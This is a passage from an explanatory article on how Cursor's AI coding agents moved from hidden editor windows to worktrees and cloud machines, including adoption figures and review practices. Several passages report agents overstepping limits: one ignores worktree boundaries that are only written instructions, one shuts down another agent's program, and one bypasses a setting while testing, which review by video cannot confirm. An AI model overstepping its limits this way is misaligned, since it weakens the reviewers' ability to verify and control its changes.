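| Several agents at once | They can overwrite each other | Until the computer slows down | Yes |

### Lint checks in the programmer's own files

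Cursor released version 0.44 on 17 December 2024, less than four months after Lunnemark's post. Its agent could now read linter errors and fix them automatically. It also saved its changes to disk automatically, whereas the hidden window had depended on the AI never saving.

If the agent writes the faulty `sendInvoice` call today, the call goes straight into the programmer's checkout file. The language server already running there reports the wrong type, and the agent corrects it. This needs no second window and very little extra memory. Because the edit is on the disk, compilers and tests can use it too. The same release had an option called Yolo Mode, which let the agent run terminal commands without asking first. The agent also received each command's exit code, a number showing whether the command succeeded. Cursor had no such feedback loop two months earlier.

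Cursor gave up independence to get this. A programmer who edits the checkout file while the agent is working on it will have the problems the hidden window prevented. That probably matters less to someone who has handed over a whole task and is waiting for the result than to someone halfway through typing a line.

The lint checks had problems at first. In the forum thread *Unrestricted loop of linter errors*, a user of version 0.44.5 reported that the agent kept making the same repair and then undoing it. Existing errors were also a problem. Staff wrote in *Cursor don't have access to Eslint errors?* that users could turn on a linting step in the settings, but that many projects already contained minor lint errors, which the hidden window's replies had normally left out. When Cursor 2.0 came out in October 2025, *New Coding Model and Agent Interface* announced that Cursor had removed the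 menu item for attaching lint errors to a prompt, because the agent could collect this information itself.

### Git worktrees

Cursor 2.0 could run up to eight agents on one prompt, each with its own copy of the project, either on a remote machine or in a Git worktree on the programmer's computer. Holguin (2025) notes in *Cursor 2.0 introduces Composer, its first coding model, and parallel agent workflows* that this reduces conflicts and can improve the result when several models try the same task.

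Most developers use Git to record versions of their code. A Git worktree is an extra working folder attached to the programmer's existing repository, usually on its own branch. An agent can save, build and test there without changing the programmer's files. When it finishes, the programmer can merge its branch or discard the folder. Unlike the folder proxy, a worktree needs no special file-system software, and Git works on Windows, macOS and Linux.

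But Git copies only the files it tracks into the new folder. Developers normally tell Git to ignore installed libraries, because anyone can download them again, and the `.env` file, because it often contains passwords. A new worktree of the invoice project would have `checkout.ts` and `billing.ts` but no `node_modules` or database password, so the shop would not start.

Cursor's current documentation, *Worktrees*, explains how to fill the gap with a file of setup commands. For a JavaScript project, these might install the libraries with `npm ci` and copy `.env` from the main folder. Cursor advises against linking to the main folder's libraries, since this can cause problems in the main folder, and recommends a fast package manager instead. By default, Cursor keeps at most 25 worktrees on a computer and deletes older ones to save disk space.

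Setup can also fail without warning. The bug report *$ROOT_WORKTREE_PATH not resolving in worktrees.json after Cursor 3.0 /worktree migration* describes one developer's setup commands, which had worked until Cursor 3. After that, the commands still installed the libraries, but all three private settings files were missing. An agent working in that folder could easily mistake a missing password for a bug in its own code.

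Worktrees also brought back the memory problem. In the forum thread *Update on Git Worktree Support (Broken LSP & AI Features)*, from around August 2026, staff said that language servers were off by default for agents' worktrees in the Agents Window, Cursor's newer interface for managing agents. They said this was deliberate, because many worktrees could start a large number of language servers. Users can turn them back on. Until they do, an agent there has to find type errors by running the compiler or a linter as a command, which it can do because its edits are on disk. LSP-usability, the one goal that the hidden window achieved, is now optional in the worktrees that partly replaced it.

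Cursor has also had difficulty deciding how strictly to separate the worktrees. In the talk *Replacing 12K LoC with a 200 LoC Skill* (2026), David Gomes described replacing 12,000 lines of Cursor's worktree code with a "skill", a file of about 200 lines of written instructions for the agent. The new version was easier to maintain and more flexible, but Cursor no longer enforced the boundary between folders. The programmer's files were safe only if the agent followed the instructions, and agents did not always behave consistently. Cursor 3 introduced the new `/worktree` command in April 2026. Cursor later built worktrees into the Agents Window, while the ordinary editor still uses the skill.

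Agents working in separate folders can still clash over ports. A local agent sometimes tries to shut down a program that another agent is running because both agents need the same port.

### Cloud agents

Cursor introduced background agents in June 2025 and renamed them cloud agents in version 2.0. Each works in its own virtual machine, a software-defined computer on a remote server with separate files, ports and memory. At first, most of these machines were blank. Jonas Nelle, who helps lead engineering for these agents, said in Latent Space's March 2026 interview *Cursor's Third Era* that the early agents could do little more than read and write code, though they obviously needed to run it to check that it worked. Cursor's own staff used them mainly for small wording changes.

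Cursor released a version that could do so in February 2026. Suppose a developer asks it to bill customers at the end of a checkout:

1. Before the first task, the developer chooses the repository and supplies any passwords the project needs. An agent installs the libraries and works out how to start the shop.
2. Cursor saves a snapshot of the machine's disk, so that later agents can start from the finished setup.
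3. The agent writes the code, starts the shop and opens it in a browser. It works from images of the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard.
4. It buys something as a test customer and opens the invoice. If the bill is for forty cents, it can fix the code and try again.
5. It opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes for the team to review, and attaches a video, screenshots and logs. The developer can also take over the machine's desktop and try the shop.

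The third and fourth steps can take a while. One task that Nelle demonstrated ran for half an hour, partly because the agent tested its work from start to finish. Cursor tells agents not to test simple wording changes, and developers can turn off testing with a command. In another task, the agent had to improve the error message that appears when someone tries to save a secret that is too long. Without instructions on how to test this, it opened the browser's developer tools and wrote a short script to fill the box with 5,000 letters.

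Better models made this practical. Nelle thought Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 had each made agents noticeably better at completing a task alone. The interviewer said models from a year earlier could not have done any of this, and Nelle's colleague Samantha Whitmore said the same was true of models from just six months earlier. If they are right, no model in 2024 could have made full use of a shadow workspace that could run code.

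A separate machine meets the goals of independence and concurrency far better than a hidden window does. The agent can't slow down the developer's laptop or take its ports, and the developer can run ten agents at once. In *Cursor agents can now control their own computers*, Nelle and Alexi Robbins give competition for the user's computer as a reason for moving agents to their own machines.

The drawback is that the project, and often the passwords needed to run it, leave the user's computer. Organisations that cannot accept this can now supply the machines themselves. Plushcap's *Cursor Blog* lists a Cursor post about this option dated 2 September 2026. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records instructions added the same day for letting agents control the screen on such machines running Linux. The model still has to receive the code it works on, as it did in 2024.

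Cursor also has to rebuild the user's setup on the remote machine. Its own cloud machines run Ubuntu, a version of Linux, so they are poorly suited to testing Windows programs. A working setup can break when a project adds a library or moves its database. Nelle said that small projects were easy to set up, but that a project whose builds take two hours without special caching would take longer to support.

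### How much work do cloud agents do at Cursor?

When Cursor released the new version in February, Nelle and Robbins reported that cloud agents created more than 30% of the company's merged pull requests. Mathew Hogan and Arvind Saripalli wrote in *How we set up our cloud agent environment*, on 30 July 2026, that their share in Cursor's main repository had grown from about one in ten in December to more than half.

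These figures count pull requests, so a one-word correction counts as much as a new feature. Cursor's own repository is also a favourable case. Hogan and Saripalli describe making the cloud environment match local development and changing the repository so that agents could run and test the code without knowing things only the staff knew. Few customers will have done as much. The rise is still too steep to dismiss, and people were deciding whether to accept each change during that time.

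Figures from Cursor's customers are less striking. According to Cursor, about a third of cloud agent conversations in June 2026 led to a pull request when the user sent only one message, and more than four in five did when the user sent twelve or more. Teams merged between 59% and 67% of these pull requests, depending on the length of the conversation. Eric Zakariasson, a Cursor engineer, said in *Building your own software factory* (2026) that only parts of the company's product and organisation ran fairly autonomously.

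### Compared with what the founders expected

In the Latent Space interview, Nelle showed an agent making almost exactly the kind of repair that Lunnemark had wanted for the copy-and-paste bug. If a user attached images to a prompt and then removed some, Cursor sent the removed images anyway. The agent recorded a video of the bug, fixed it, and recorded the same steps again without the bug. Nelle said that bugs like this used to take a long time to reproduce, and that a developer could now merge such a fix in about 90 seconds.

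The founders were less accurate about how quickly people would hand over larger tasks. By the time of the interview, more people at Cursor's customers used agents than Tab. Cursor had also removed a file editor from an internal version of its website because, Nelle said, people without one would "naturally leave more to the agent". They could still edit files in the desktop program.

Lunnemark's argument that people need to see a first version before they know what they want has held up better, though the agent now does more of the work between drafts. Nelle found that the first video often showed something imperfect but worth continuing, and that two or three more messages were enough to finish it. For a task that might run for three days, Nelle recommended spending a few hours on the plan first.

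Lunnemark left Anysphere in October 2025 to found Integrous Research, an AI safety lab, according to the entry *Arvid Lunnemark* in the online directory NeuronFeed. Verdict reported from a regulatory filing that Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026. Cursor has continued to move towards delegation under its new owner. In September it introduced Projects, which can start work on a schedule or in response to an event in a connected service, according to Amplifying.

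### Reviewing work that nobody watched

Programmers looked at every Tab suggestion before accepting it, but they may see nothing from a cloud agent until it finishes a pull request with hundreds of changed lines. Nelle said that reading all this code had become a bottleneck, and Cursor's answer was to have programmers start with the video.

Videos make misunderstandings easier to spot. Whitmore gave the example of a developer who asks for a toggle and gets a checkbox, and who might otherwise notice only after downloading and running the branch. Videos also make it practical to give the same task to several models. Nelle said that nobody wants to read four versions of a 700-line change, but watching four 20-second videos is easy.

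Yet Nelle also said that a video is "not a substitute for reviewing code", and the invoice example shows why. If the agent writes `sendInvoice(7, 4000)` and the test customer happens to be number 7, the video will show a forty-dollar bill reaching the right person. After the merge, though, every customer's bill will go to customer 7. Anyone who read that line would probably notice the fixed customer number, even though the video looked flawless.

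The software in the video may also differ slightly from the software the team merges. In one of Nelle and Robbins's examples, the agent was working on a page hidden by a setting. It bypassed the setting to test the page, then restored the setting before submitting the code. This was sensible, but a reviewer who relied on the video could not tell whether the agent had restored everything.

Whitmore still usually reads the code after watching the video. Cursor's developers also rely on Bugbot, the company's automated reviewer, and tell each other not to leave its comments unanswered. Bugbot adds a check, but it also means that part of the review now depends on another AI.

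The amount of code to review is also growing. Cursor's usage data show that the median pull request has more than doubled in size since January, and Hyrax (2026) says that 13.8% of merged pull requests now change at least 1,000 lines. Hyrax warns that teams can no longer assume a person has seen every change, because agents increasingly commit code (record it in Git) by themselves. Hyrax sells a code-review product, so it has an interest in the warning, and a person can still read a change after an agent commits it. But reading a thousand-line change takes far longer than watching the video, and neither Git nor the video records whether anyone has read the change.
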